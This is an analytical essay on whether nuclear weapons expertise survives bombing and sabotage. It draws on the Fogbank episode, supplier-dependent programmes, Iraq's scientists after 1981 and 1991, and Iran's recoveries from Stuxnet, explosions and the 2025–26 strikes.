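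In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied having lost the recipe for Fogbank or forgotten how to produce it. It said that any new plant for such a complex material would run into trouble, and conceded only that the retirements had "further complicated" the job. By then it had been making good Fogbank since the spring of 2008. The Center also objected to press reports that used the GAO's findings as proof of fading expertise, because it read the findings as a record of terrible management.

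Both explanations are probably right, and the GAO gives both. It notes that the delay in opening the plant matches the delay in the warhead almost exactly. The agency could have made up for the lost skill if it had kept the two years it had planned for relearning. But people who remembered how to do the work would not have needed those two years. The case also mixes the two forms of knowledge, since some of what was lost was explicit and could have been kept if someone had written it down.

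Fogbank is relevant to bombing because the staff could do much of their relearning only in a working plant. The new plant opened late, which delayed the relearning. Engineers at the invented enrichment plant would face the same delay if they had to wait for a finished hall. A surviving pilot plant would let them start sooner, so a state that expects air strikes has good reason to hide one.

The length of the gap also matters. Roughly fifteen years passed between the end of production and the opening of the new plant, and nearly all the experts were gone by then. A rich country with advanced laboratories then needed about two years to make usable material. The loss should be much smaller after a gap of two or three years with the same people still employed, though we can't tell from Fogbank how much smaller.

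An internal NNSA review of an earlier warhead had already warned against assuming that the agency could repeat a job just because it had done it once. The agency made that mistake with Fogbank in 2000, when it dropped the idea of developing an easier substitute partly because it had made the original before and was confident it could do so again. A government that has just lost a plant to bombing may be just as overconfident about how soon it can resume production.

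### Borrowed know-how

Bombing should do more lasting damage to a state that got its know-how from a supplier than to one that developed its own. The supplied state may never have learned the unwritten part, and its supplier may not help again after an attack.

Pakistan successfully borrowed nuclear know-how from China. American officials said that China had given it the detailed design of a bomb that had already worked in a test. Dennis cites press reports that China also handed over blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. He thinks this help had little effect on how quickly Pakistan got its own bomb. By the American account in MacKenzie's book, Pakistan's engineers needed several years to master the design, and one official remarked that a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". They succeeded because Pakistan had an organisation that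 could learn by trial and error. Once they had, an attacker could not have removed the skill by cutting Pakistan off from China.

China itself had lost a nuclear supplier. The Soviet Union trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers and supplied a reactor, but it broke a promise to provide a sample bomb. Its weapon designers said so little that their Chinese hosts remembered them as "mute monks". Moscow withdrew its experts in 1960, and China tested a bomb four years later. A programme can survive the loss of a supplier that has already trained enough of its people.

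Libya had no such base. It had bought centrifuges and been promised a great deal more, but it gave up the programme in 2003 without ever running an enrichment plant. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that a state still has to know how to run a research and development programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have been held back by their own politics, bureaucracy and culture. The ability to run such a programme is also know-how, but it belongs to an organisation, and suppliers can't ship it with the equipment.

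Syria is the only one of these borrowers that an enemy bombed. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in its eastern desert. American officials said the following year that North Korea had helped with the project and that the building resembled the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon. Syria cleared the site within weeks and is not known to have started another reactor. It may have stopped because the essential skill was North Korean, but it had other reasons to stop. Israel had found a site that was supposed to be secret and could have bombed a second one, international inspectors were asking questions, and civil war broke out in 2011. The case is therefore only weak evidence that borrowed know-how doesn't survive bombing.

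North Korea's engineers had built and run the Yongbyon reactor, and they restarted it twice. The country shut it down in 1994 under an agreement with the United States, and had it running again in early 2003, about two months after expelling the inspectors. In 2007 it closed the reactor again and agreed to disable it, and in 2008 it blew up the cooling tower. In April 2013 it announced that it would restart the reactor, and by September satellite images showed signs that the reactor was running.

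North Korean engineers restarted a reactor fairly promptly after breaks of eight and six years. This is evidence against the view that such skills fade within two or three years, but weaker evidence than it seems, because the reactor was still standing both times and its operators still had jobs in the nuclear programme. During the second break the country also built an enrichment plant, so its engineers had other work to do. The two restarts do show that a state can preserve operating skill for most of a decade without operating the plant, as long as it keeps the team together.

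Dennis concludes more generally that a state like North Korea will be difficult to stop if it has time, resources and a civilian nuclear programme, and makes the bomb a priority. He calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. The programme will fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. He values the delay mainly because it gives diplomacy and economic pressure time to work. His view fits the evidence better than uninvention does, at least over the periods that matter after an air strike. The value of destroying or interrupting tacit knowledge therefore depends on whether someone uses the time.

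### How hard it is to learn the skill again

Lost skill matters less if other people can pick it up easily. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled imports. He studied the history of about twenty national programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He concluded that the technology had once been a real barrier but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary industry caught up.

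In a passage quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), Kemp writes that "a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians" could build a plant big enough to supply a small weapons programme. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives a slightly different count in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, saying that 13 of the 20 states had no outside help.

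These figures are hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's, in which seven of eighteen attempts succeeded and the successes took fifteen years on average. Much of the gap probably arises because Fuhrmann and Kemp define success differently. Fuhrmann counts the years until a country had a large plant, while Kemp asks whether it could make simple machines that work. Fuhrmann's threshold is more relevant to a government that wants fuel for power stations, and Kemp's to one that wants a few bombs after losing its main plants.

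If Kemp is right, a large enrichment programme with thousands of people on its payroll needs only a few dozen of them, or a few dozen others with good general training. This weakens the argument that know-how survives because there are too many experts to remove, since a small team is easier to find and to frighten. But it weakens even more the argument that know-how is lost because skills fade, since a state has little need of its experienced staff if newcomers can learn the same work in a few years.

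As Jenkins summarises Kemp, export controls still force a state to develop the technology itself and to spend time on troubleshooting. People acquire tacit knowledge by troubleshooting, and the staff of a bombed programme have already done it once. Kemp also thinks a state needs an organisation that can run a research programme. The staff have already worked in one, and the attack removes that advantage only if the organisation breaks up.

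Some of the skill has also moved into equipment that anyone can buy. Dennis describes how physicists in the 1930s struggled to build cyclotrons, an early kind of particle accelerator, from papers published by the inventor's group at Berkeley. A laboratory in Washington ensured success by hiring a Berkeley graduate. Today a company can order an accelerator from a manufacturer. Similarly, a machine now does calculations that once occupied rooms full of people.

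MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this makes the work easier, but they doubt it removes the need for experience. Their example is Iraq before 1991, which bought a great deal of specialised equipment abroad and still struggled because it lacked skilled people. That was 35 years ago, and the boundary has surely moved since. Nobody can tell from published work how far it has moved in weapon design, because the people who know are not free to write about it.

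Another criticism of the thesis is based on what happened after the United States stopped testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that a test ban, even without disarmament, might cause designers' knowledge to gradually be lost, and many designers feared the same. The last American test was in 1992. The laboratories then turned to simulation, smaller experiments and the refurbishment of old warheads, and by 2009 they had been certifying their weapons for 17 years without an explosion. They had changed what a competent designer does and kept recruiting and training people to do it. On this view, tacit knowledge depends less on any particular practice than on a community that regards the work as worth doing and decides for itself who is good at it.

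That seems right as far as it goes, but without a full test nobody can show that the new designers' judgement is as good as that of the old ones. The lesson for bombing is that an institution which survives can usually find its people something to practise on. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, makes a similar assumption, counting the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament hard to reverse. The state would also have to dismantle the institutions and materials behind the weapons, and people would have to come to think about them differently.

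### What fades, and over what period

Different kinds of know-how seem to disappear for different reasons, and at very different speeds.

| Kind of know-how | What makes it disappear | Evidence on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings, data and computer programs | Nobody kept a copy, or nobody wrote them down | No fading while a copy exists |
| Running a plant the state built itself | The team breaks up | Prompt restarts after six and eight years in North Korea, with the team kept together |
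| Making a difficult material | The plant closes and the experts leave | Serious loss within about fifteen years for Fogbank, and about two years to recover |
| Judgement in warhead design | A generation leaves without training successors | Probably decades, but no country has stopped for long enough to find out |
| Skill supplied from abroad | The supplier leaves | Possibly immediate, if the supplier trained nobody |

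None of these cases shows an intact team losing much of its ability within two or three years. In Fogbank, the clearest case of loss, most of the experts had left, and the British veterans struggled because they had been only part of a team. So an attacker who leaves the team intact and waits for its members to forget will probably wait a long time. Scattering them among other jobs would work faster, and that may also happen without an attack if their government runs out of money or loses interest.

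The evidence is thin, however, and a good part of it comes from laboratories with an interest in the answer. Restart dates are a poor measure of skill, because they also depend on politics, money and the state of the buildings. A better study would follow a team of identified members through a break of known length and record how much of its output it had to reject before and after. Comparing breaks of two, five and ten years in the same kind of work would show how fast the skill fades. Outsiders rarely get such access to a weapons programme. They came closest in Iraq, where inspectors could question many of the same experts more than a decade after the bombing of 1991.

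## Iraq, 1981 to 2003: the same experts after two bombing campaigns

Iraq's nuclear scientists survived two bombing campaigns ten years apart, but their nuclear work continued only after the first. After Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981, Saddam Hussein's government put them to work on a secret enrichment programme, which had several thousand staff by early 1991. An American-led coalition bombed that programme during the Gulf War. Iraq never restarted the programme, although many of its leading scientists were still in the country when American forces invaded in 2003.

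The experts survived both bombing campaigns, so their survival can't explain why the outcomes differed. Almost everything else changed between the two periods, including Saddam's orders, the funding, the foreign suppliers and the inspectors' powers. Iraq is still an unusually well-documented case, because American investigators could question the scientists and read many of their papers after the 2003 invasion.

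### A new craft after Osirak

Iraq lost a reactor in the raid but very little know-how. Israeli aircraft destroyed the larger of two French-supplied reactors before it had ever run, so the scientists had not yet learned to operate it. The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), argues that the reactor would have been a poor source of plutonium, and that the French technicians and IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed any attempt to produce it.

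In one respect the programme had more expertise after the raid than before it. Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, had been in prison since 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. Saddam brought him back in September 1981, told him to build a bomb in secret, and eventually put him in charge. According to Lewis (2005), other Iraqi scientists who have written about the period also date the secret enrichment effort to the days just after the attack.

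Scholars disagree about how serious the weapons work had been before that. Reiter, relying on a memoir by the Iraqi physicist Khidhir Hamza, says Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used newer Iraqi sources, including interviews with several of the scientists, and found that the earlier effort was "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife). In her view, the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route.

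That route required the staff to learn different skills. The fullest account is *Nuclear*, a volume of the 2004 report by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for banned weapons after the invasion. In January 1982 Iraq's atomic energy commission opened an office for enrichment research and staffed it largely with its own people, several hundred at most. They investigated nearly every known method. One team worked with lasers until 1988 without confirming that it had separated any uranium. Another studied gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through fine barriers, before switching to centrifuges in 1987. Iraq also invested heavily in electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight.

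By early 1991 the electromagnetic machines had yielded a few micrograms of enriched uranium, and the centrifuge team had a single machine running on a test stand. The team had needed a good deal of outside help to build even that. Its progress was slow until August 1988, when German engineers brought European design data to Baghdad, and the Iraqis copied it immediately.

We can therefore learn little from Osirak about how fast experts can rebuild something they have built before. Iraq never replaced the reactor. Its scientists used their general training, and an organisation that could hire more people, to attempt enrichment for the first time. Ten years was not especially slow for that, given Fuhrmann's average of fifteen for a large centrifuge plant.

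The slow progress is also the best argument that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. According to Reiter, Jeremy Tamsett argued in a 2004 article that Iraq could not overcome the problems it faced with enrichment. Reiter disagrees. He doubts that the reactor would ever have supplied enough plutonium, and by 1991 the Iraqis had not solved several problems of bomb design that they would have faced with either material. Jafar estimated in 1990 that the centrifuges would be ready in 1993 or 1994.

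Braut-Hegghammer agrees with part of each argument. She describes the programme after the raid as grossly inefficient, but judges that it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a weapons capability a decade later. At a seminar reported by VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, she suggested that Iraq could have succeeded during the 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), she puts much of the blame on weak institutions, which left the dictators unable to manage a nuclear programme even with plenty of foreign help. Iraq still had its experts after the raid but used them poorly.

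Outsiders had trouble seeing what the experts were doing. In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), CIA analysts judged that the 1981 raid had set the programme back significantly without changing Iraq's long-range ambitions. They still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon" programme. They expected Iraq to get material for a bomb from a reactor, if at all, and thought it could not do so before the 1990s without a lot more foreign help. They did suspect an interest in laser enrichment but rightly doubted that it would work soon. Iraq's enrichment office had by then been open for more than a year, but a few hundred people doing research in existing buildings are much harder to spot than a new reactor.

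### Where the staff and budget figures come from

Writers who think the raid backfired often say it expanded the programme from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Reiter gives these figures and cites Iraqi sources, Jafar's memoir and an interview with Hamza.

In CNN's *National Terrorism Alert Goes Up; Interview With Saddam's Bomb Maker* (2003), Hamza said that 400 "scientists and technologists" had been running the programme and that Iraq had invested $400 million by the time of the raid. Afterwards, he said, "we became 7,000 with a $10 billion investment". These sums are totals over several years, not annual budgets. Hamza did not say when the programme reached its larger size.

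Hamza is not a reliable witness. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the programme and defected in 1995, called him a "professional liar". David Albright, a former weapons inspector who once wrote an article with Hamza, came to think he had begun to exaggerate his experiences. Some former American officials have defended him. Jafar was in a much better position to know, though Reiter does not say which of the four numbers are in Jafar's memoir.

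The Iraq Survey Group's figures roughly support the growth in staff. It counted several hundred people in 1982 and several thousand in early 1991. It also found that Iraq did not take serious steps to build a nuclear infrastructure until near the end of its 1980–1988 war with Iran. Iraq set up its bomb-design group in 1987 and 1988, and began building the main electromagnetic plant in late 1987. If most of the hiring came that late, the raid can't be the only reason for it. The raid probably explains the secrecy and the choice of method better than it explains the size of the programme in 1991.

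### What inspectors did after 1991 that bombs had not done

In early 1991 coalition aircraft bombed nearly all of Iraq's key nuclear plants. The coalition did not know about Rashdiya, where the engineers were developing centrifuges, or Al Furat, where Iraq planned to manufacture and operate them, so it bombed neither site. After the bombing the centrifuge team still had its people, its drawings and its main workplace.

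The UN Security Council then made Iraq accept inspections under the ceasefire terms. Iraq at first tried to hide the programme. At the end of May 1991 Kamel ordered his staff to collect all the documents and equipment that would show Iraq had broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the army moved them from place to place. Inspectors seized parts of the electromagnetic machines that summer. Iraq then admitted to the enrichment programme, dug up large quantities of equipment and handed them over for destruction.

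In September the inspectors seized papers on weapons design, and Iraq admitted the purpose of Al Athir, the complex where it had planned to develop and assemble bombs. Coalition air forces had damaged Al Athir without knowing what it was for. The IAEA demolished it between April and June 1992. Inspectors also sealed a uranium mine, and Iraq's highly enriched reactor fuel was removed from the country.

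The inspectors could use a seized document or machine part to make the government hand over items that pilots would not have known to bomb. They removed much more of the equipment than the bombing had, but the people who knew how to use it stayed in Iraq.

### What Iraq kept

Iraq formally dissolved the weapons programme in March 1992, and Kamel began moving its staff into companies under the Military Industrialization Commission, the state body for arms production. The moves often kept working groups together. Most of the chemists ended up at Ibn Sina, the materials scientists at Al Raya, and the electromagnetic separation team at Al Tahadi.

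Some of the new jobs kept old skills in use. Chemists at Ibn Sina purified phosphoric acid and separated rare-earth metals, using processes similar to those for extracting uranium. Engineers at Al Tahadi built an ion laboratory partly from the old programme's components. One of them told the Survey Group that the head of the military industry had instructed him in 1997 to continue this work to preserve the electromagnetic method.

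Other jobs had nothing to do with nuclear work. Global Policy Forum quoted Imad Khadduri, a scientist from the programme, as saying that the government diverted "the whole cadre" to repairing power stations, oil refineries and telephone exchanges. He said he had visited every scientist involved in the repairs and that none of the companies that later employed them did weapons work.

Three months into the search, David Kay, the Survey Group's first leader, told Congress in his *Statement on the Interim Progress Report* (2003) that some of the programme's key technical groups had "remained largely intact". Some scientists believed that the government had preserved the groups so that it could restart the programme one day, but none could produce an order or plan to prove it. According to the final report, the way Iraq had moved its engineers fitted a plan to preserve knowledge, but it might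 simply have sent them where it needed them most.

Iraq also kept records. Kamel's 1991 order required a senior scientist to keep at least one complete set of nuclear documents and some equipment. After Kamel defected in August 1995, Iraq gave the inspectors a large collection of papers and hardware, but not the full set of centrifuge documents that the German engineers had supplied. The gap still troubled the IAEA in 1997.

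Mahdi Obeidi, who had led the centrifuge programme, buried drawings and centrifuge parts in his garden. They stayed there throughout the inspections, and he gave them to American investigators in 2003. He later published a memoir called *The Bomb in My Garden*.

It is unclear whether Obeidi was acting on orders. He and the engineer at Al Tahadi both said they had official approval. Kay accepted that senior officials had told several scientists to hide such material, but the final report called Obeidi's case isolated and said he had apparently acted against the regime's instructions. The orders may have changed. An official could have told him to hide the material in 1991, and the government could have wanted everything handed over after Kamel's defection.

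The buried drawings and parts would have saved a new programme much of the design work. According to the Survey Group, Iraq would still have had to redevelop and test its manufacturing methods, make thousands of machines, produce tonnes of uranium gas and gain experience in running a plant. The team had tested just one machine with uranium before the war, so it had almost no skill in operating a plant to lose.

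### Why the Survey Group thought the ability had decayed

Charles Duelfer, who took over from Kay, published the final report in the autumn of 2004. It concluded that Iraq's ability to rebuild a weapons programme had "progressively decayed" after 1991, and that its "intellectual capital" had decayed too. These are separate claims, because a country that loses its factories can lose the ability to rebuild even if its scientists remember everything. The report has stronger evidence for the decline in Iraq's ability to rebuild than for the decline in its scientists' skills.

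A former scientist at the atomic energy commission told the Iraq Survey Group that many of his colleagues left in 1999 because conditions were so poor. Saddam then raised salaries and forbade scientists to quit. Pay had also been a problem in the military industry, where Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, who became its head in 1997, had abolished the extra pay of former nuclear staff. The group's report describes him as having no apparent loyalty to them.

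The equipment was in a bad state too. In 2001 the machines in the main workshop at Tuwaitha, Iraq's largest nuclear research centre, worked badly or not at all. The commission ordered new ones. Staff who had helped choose and install these called them "cheap Taiwanese machines" that were prone to break. A former vice president of the commission said the aim was to re-create practical research capabilities, which suggests he thought the commission had lost them. Inspectors had also destroyed specialised equipment, and some from Al Athir had disappeared in the confusion of hiding and moving things.

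The Iraq Survey Group judged that nobody in Iraq had worked on nuclear weapons design since 1991. Before the 1991 war, the scientists had made a few small uranium castings of relatively poor quality, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had solved the casting problems since. They never traced the missing design drawings that had worried the IAEA in 2003. Some written knowledge may therefore have survived, though nobody was practising the skills that went with it.

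The best-known project of the former bomb designers was an electromagnetic gun. Khalid Ibrahim Said, who had led the design group before 1991, started the project in 1999, officially to shoot down aircraft. At best, the gun fired a 28-gram projectile at 885 metres per second, roughly the speed of a rifle bullet. Said recruited several old colleagues and wanted to train young scientists in applied physics. The Survey Group thought the work preserved skills a bomb programme could use, but found no good evidence that this was its purpose.

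Amir al-Saadi, a former scientific adviser to Saddam, considered the gun worthless as an air-defence weapon. He said that science in Iraq had declined under sanctions, and that the new generation could not distinguish proving an idea from being able to mass-produce it. In his account, Saddam let any scientist present him with an idea, and people who stood to gain then lobbied for the money. This may be better evidence of a failing organisation than of individual scientists forgetting what they knew, because a team can keep its members but lose the managers who would have told it to stop.

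The report does not compare anyone's work in 2002 with the same person's work in 1990, so it does not measure how much a particular scientist had forgotten. Much of it depends on interviews with people in custody or afraid of prosecution, who had reason to play down what they could do. The Iraq Survey Group also warned that detainees might attribute knowledge to people who could not contradict them, such as the dead. Several colleagues suspected that Said had been thinking about restarting the centrifuge programme, but he had been killed at an American roadblock in April 2003.

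Kay's and Duelfer's findings don't really contradict each other, because Kay was describing whether the groups still existed and Duelfer was describing what Iraq could have done with them. A group of centrifuge engineers can stay together for ten years without having any centrifuges to work on.

Saddam's behaviour was inconsistent. He said he wanted to keep the programme's intellectual capital, and by 2000 he was calling its former staff "my people". Huwaysh recalled an order to Fadil al-Janabi, the head of the atomic energy commission, to keep nuclear scientists together and available for new projects. But when al-Janabi asked in about March 2001 to bring the commission's former researchers back to Tuwaitha, Saddam refused because the military industry needed them, so if he was saving them for a bomb, he was willing to put other work first.

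### The mistaken estimate of 2002

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies wrongly judged, in a joint estimate, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and could build a weapon before the end of the decade. The Survey Group found no indication that Iraq had resumed work on fissile material or weapons after 1991.

The agencies relied most on Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but Iraq wanted them for artillery rockets. They also pointed to purchases of magnets and machine tools, and to signs that Iraq was rebuilding its staff of weapons specialists. British intelligence had reasoned similarly. In an assessment reproduced by the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the war, analysts accepted that the IAEA had effectively dismantled the programme but judged that Iraq was pursuing a new one. They admitted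 to having "very little intelligence", but cited a report that nuclear scientists had been "recalled to work" in the autumn of 1998.

Hamza said much the same in November 2000, when he told an audience at the Carnegie Endowment (2000) that Saddam was still pursuing the bomb and that a team of qualified Iraqi scientists and technicians made this possible. He added that Iran had no such team.

The experts' survival made ambiguous purchases look more sinister, since a machine tool is more worrying in a country with people who know how to use it to make centrifuges. The experts probably did not cause the mistake on their own, because no one would have inferred a bomb programme from a group of engineers repairing power stations. Analysts were also right that Saddam met nuclear scientists more often after 1999 and that the commission's budget rose sharply from 2000.

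Even Huwaysh, who ran the organisation that was buying the new machines for Tuwaitha, could not tell whether his colleagues were rebuilding the bomb programme or only their workshop. He wrongly suspected that the machines were part of a plan to restart the programme, partly because Said and Janabi had both worked in the old one.

The CIA had made the opposite mistake in 1983, when it saw no weapons programme although the enrichment office was already at work. In both years Iraq had the experts, and analysts had to guess what their government was asking them to do. Knowing that a state's experts are alive does not help much with that guess. Their survival also makes it hard for a government that has stopped its programme to prove it, because the scientists could always start again.

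### Why the two outcomes differed

Several explanations compete, and most of them changed at the same time.

| | After the 1981 raid | After the 1991 war |
|---|---|---|
| Saddam's decision | Build a bomb in secret | End the programme and get sanctions lifted |
| Inspectors | Visited declared sites | Searched widely and supervised destruction until 1998, and returned in late 2002 |
| Foreign help | German engineers, European machinery and drawings | Largely cut off by sanctions |
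| Money | Heavy spending, most clearly from the late 1980s | Scarce until oil-for-food revenue arrived after 1996 |
| Staff | Grew from several hundred to several thousand | Moved to other work, often in groups |
| Result | Close to a weapons capability within ten years | No programme twelve years later |

Saddam's decisions most directly explain the different outcomes. He told Jafar to build a bomb in 1981 and ended the programme in 1991. But he ended it partly in response to sanctions and inspections, so that decision was not independent of them. Several senior Iraqis assumed he would have restarted the programme once the sanctions were gone. If they were right, sanctions held it back by changing his priorities as well as by keeping out equipment.

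Foreign supplies probably mattered more than one would guess from the number of scientists who survived. The centrifuge team had advanced in the late 1980s with German designs and European manufacturing equipment. After 1990 it still had many of the designs, but it had barely started to master the foreign know-how, and it could no longer easily buy the machines or hire the people who had explained the designs.

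The years from 1998 to 2002 allow a rough test of some of the other explanations. The inspectors left in December 1998 and stayed away for nearly four years. Iraq had money coming in under a UN programme that let it sell oil to buy civilian goods, and its atomic energy commission was expanding. It still did not restart its weapons work, so neither the daily presence of inspectors nor a lack of cash can have been the only thing stopping it. But the sanctions were still in force, and Saddam had reason to expect an attack if he was caught restarting the work.

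Faded skill could also have played a part. Jamal Jafar, who had designed one of the pre-war centrifuges, told investigators that he did not think Iraq could have rebuilt such a complicated programme under the conditions of 2002. But those conditions included broken machines, sanctions and a shortage of suppliers, and he did not say how much of the difficulty came from his colleagues being out of practice.

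After 1991 nobody asked the scientists to build a bomb, so the history would look much the same even if they had remembered everything. Only an attempt could have shown how much they had lost. If Saddam had ordered a restart in 1999 and the engineers had got a centrifuge running again within a year or two, that would have been strong evidence that their skill had lasted. If they had needed most of another decade with the same money and suppliers as before, fading skill would have been a likely reason.

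After the single raid in 1981, no one attacked Iraq's secret programme for almost ten years, and its progress in that period supports the view that strikes only delay a programme. The years after 1991 fit the view that know-how is not enough, because the experts who stayed in the country produced no programme for twelve years. But the bombing was the shortest part of the pressure on them. Inspectors had also removed the equipment, sanctions had limited what Iraq could buy, and Saddam had decided to wait. We therefore can't tell from Iraq how much air strikes alone would have achieved.

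## Iran, 2010 to 2026: how quickly a damaged programme was rebuilt

Saboteurs damaged Iran's enrichment programme at least four times between 2009 and 2021, and each time Iran made up most of the loss within about a year. By contrast, sixteen months after the air strikes of June 2025, the IAEA had seen no repairs at any of the bombed sites.

As in Iraq, most of the nuclear staff survived every attack, but Iran is a better test of rebuilding speed because its government clearly wanted its plants back after each act of sabotage. Until June 2025, inspectors could also count the centrifuges in the enrichment halls. But since February 2021 Iran has kept them out of the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the agency's board.

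### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm, probably American and Israeli, that infected the control systems at the Natanz enrichment plant. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The usual estimate is that it broke about 1,000 centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security made this estimate in 2010 from IAEA inspection reports, which showed that Iran had disconnected roughly that many in one part of the plant around the end of 2009.

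Iran had some 8,700 centrifuges installed at Natanz at the time, but fewer than 4,000 were enriching uranium. It therefore had thousands of machines it had not yet put to use, as well as its halls, workshops and staff. By November 2010 about 4,800 centrifuges were enriching, roughly as many as in mid-2009.

*The New York Times* reported in 2012 that officials in the Obama administration believed the worm and related sabotage had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka disagreed in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, a 2013 article in the *RUSI Journal*. She found the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and judged that the 2009 version of the worm was neither very effective nor well timed. She thought that, in hindsight, it might even have benefited Iran on balance.

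Her doubts about the damage are reasonable. Iran's first centrifuge model, the IR-1, often broke without sabotage, and an inspector's count can show that machines are gone but not why. The officials may have been comparing Iran's progress with how fast it would have expanded without interference, which no count can show. But Iran produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009, so a two-year delay is hard to find in the record.

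Stuxnet provides little evidence about how well know-how survives a serious loss. The engineers had to find a fault in a plant they knew and swap in machines they already had, but they did not have to build anything new.

### The explosions of 2020 and 2021

In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges, which enrich uranium several times faster than the IR-1. Press reports quoted estimates of a one- to two-year delay. Iran opened a replacement assembly line nine months later, in April 2021.

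The next day another explosion cut the power to the underground enrichment hall at Natanz and damaged many of its centrifuges. Intelligence officials told *The New York Times* that Iran might need at least nine months to restore production. Within a week Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent for the first time, in a smaller plant at the same site. Most of the underground hall was working again by the autumn. That June a drone damaged a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. Iran resumed production there within months and later moved the work to Isfahan and Natanz.

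The 2021 forecasts covered how long Iran would need to repair the damage, but not what it could do in the meantime with the equipment that still worked. If the sabotage was meant to keep Iran further from a bomb, the April explosion may have failed even while the main hall was out of action, because uranium enriched to 60 per cent is much closer to weapons grade than anything Iran had made before.

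These recoveries are better evidence of lasting know-how than the recovery from Stuxnet, because Iran had to replace a specialised building and its equipment. But the organisation was intact, other workshops were still making parts, and nobody bombed the new assembly line from the air. Despite sabotage, which may have slowed the growth, Iran went from about 6,000 installed centrifuges under the 2015 nuclear deal to nearly 22,000 by June 2025.

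Iran also began to build deeper underground. In September 2020 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of its nuclear organisation, said a larger assembly hall would be built in the mountains near Natanz, at the site now known as Pickaxe Mountain.

### The two air campaigns

Iran lost far more in June 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and it saw "no identifiable route" left to weapons-grade uranium at those plants (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been running.

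In the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, former IAEA official Tariq Rauf describes damage beyond the enrichment halls. The attackers destroyed the plants at Isfahan that turn uranium into gas for the centrifuges and into the metal a bomb requires, and they damaged a centrifuge factory. Israel also killed a number of leading scientists in the same campaign, though most of the workforce survived.

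The IAEA found that the June strikes had spared 13 of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, including the Bushehr power station and several research laboratories. None of the 13 is an enrichment plant. Iran may also have had centrifuges or parts in storage. The IAEA can't say how many, because it had not seen the centrifuge workshops for more than four years before the strikes.

The war that began on 28 February 2026 added less to the damage at the known nuclear sites. In satellite images, the IAEA saw damage to entrance buildings at the main Natanz plant and severe damage to a plant at Khondab that makes heavy water, which some reactors use. Most of the targets listed in the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) were military, such as command posts, air defences and missile launch sites. The Institute for Science and International Security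 (2026) complained that the IAEA's June report omitted attacks on sites linked to nuclear weapons work, so the full damage may be greater.

| Attack | What Iran lost | What it kept | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges, by the usual estimate | Halls, workshops and thousands of unused machines | About a year |
| Explosion, July 2020 | An assembly building | Enrichment halls and the workshops making parts | Nine months to a replacement |
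| Explosion, April 2021 | Power supply and many centrifuges | A smaller enrichment plant and the workshops | Higher enrichment within a week, most of the main hall by autumn |
| Strikes, June 2025 | Nearly 22,000 centrifuges and the plants for uranium gas and metal | Probably most of the 60 per cent uranium, and perhaps hidden parts | No repairs seen by October 2026 |
| War from February 2026 | Buildings at Natanz and the heavy water plant | Much the same as before the war | No repairs seen by October 2026 |

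### Grossi's forecast and what followed

Days after the June 2025 strikes, Grossi told CBS News that Iran could have a few cascades enriching uranium again "in a matter of months". A cascade is a group of centrifuges, often about 170, joined by pipes so that each stage enriches the uranium a little more. In October 2025 Grossi still said that military action would have only short-term effects, according to Iran International's *UN nuclear chief says military action cannot destroy Iran nuclear program* (2025).

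A year later, on 27 October 2026, he told the Security Council that the IAEA had seen no repairs to the damage from either war, according to *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WGAU.

Grossi's forecast described what Iran was able to do, so it could have been right even though Iran did not soon rebuild its known plants. His later statement covers only what the IAEA could see at damaged sites. A few cascades fit into a modest hall, which could be anywhere, so nobody outside Iran can yet show that it hasn't rebuilt some capacity elsewhere.

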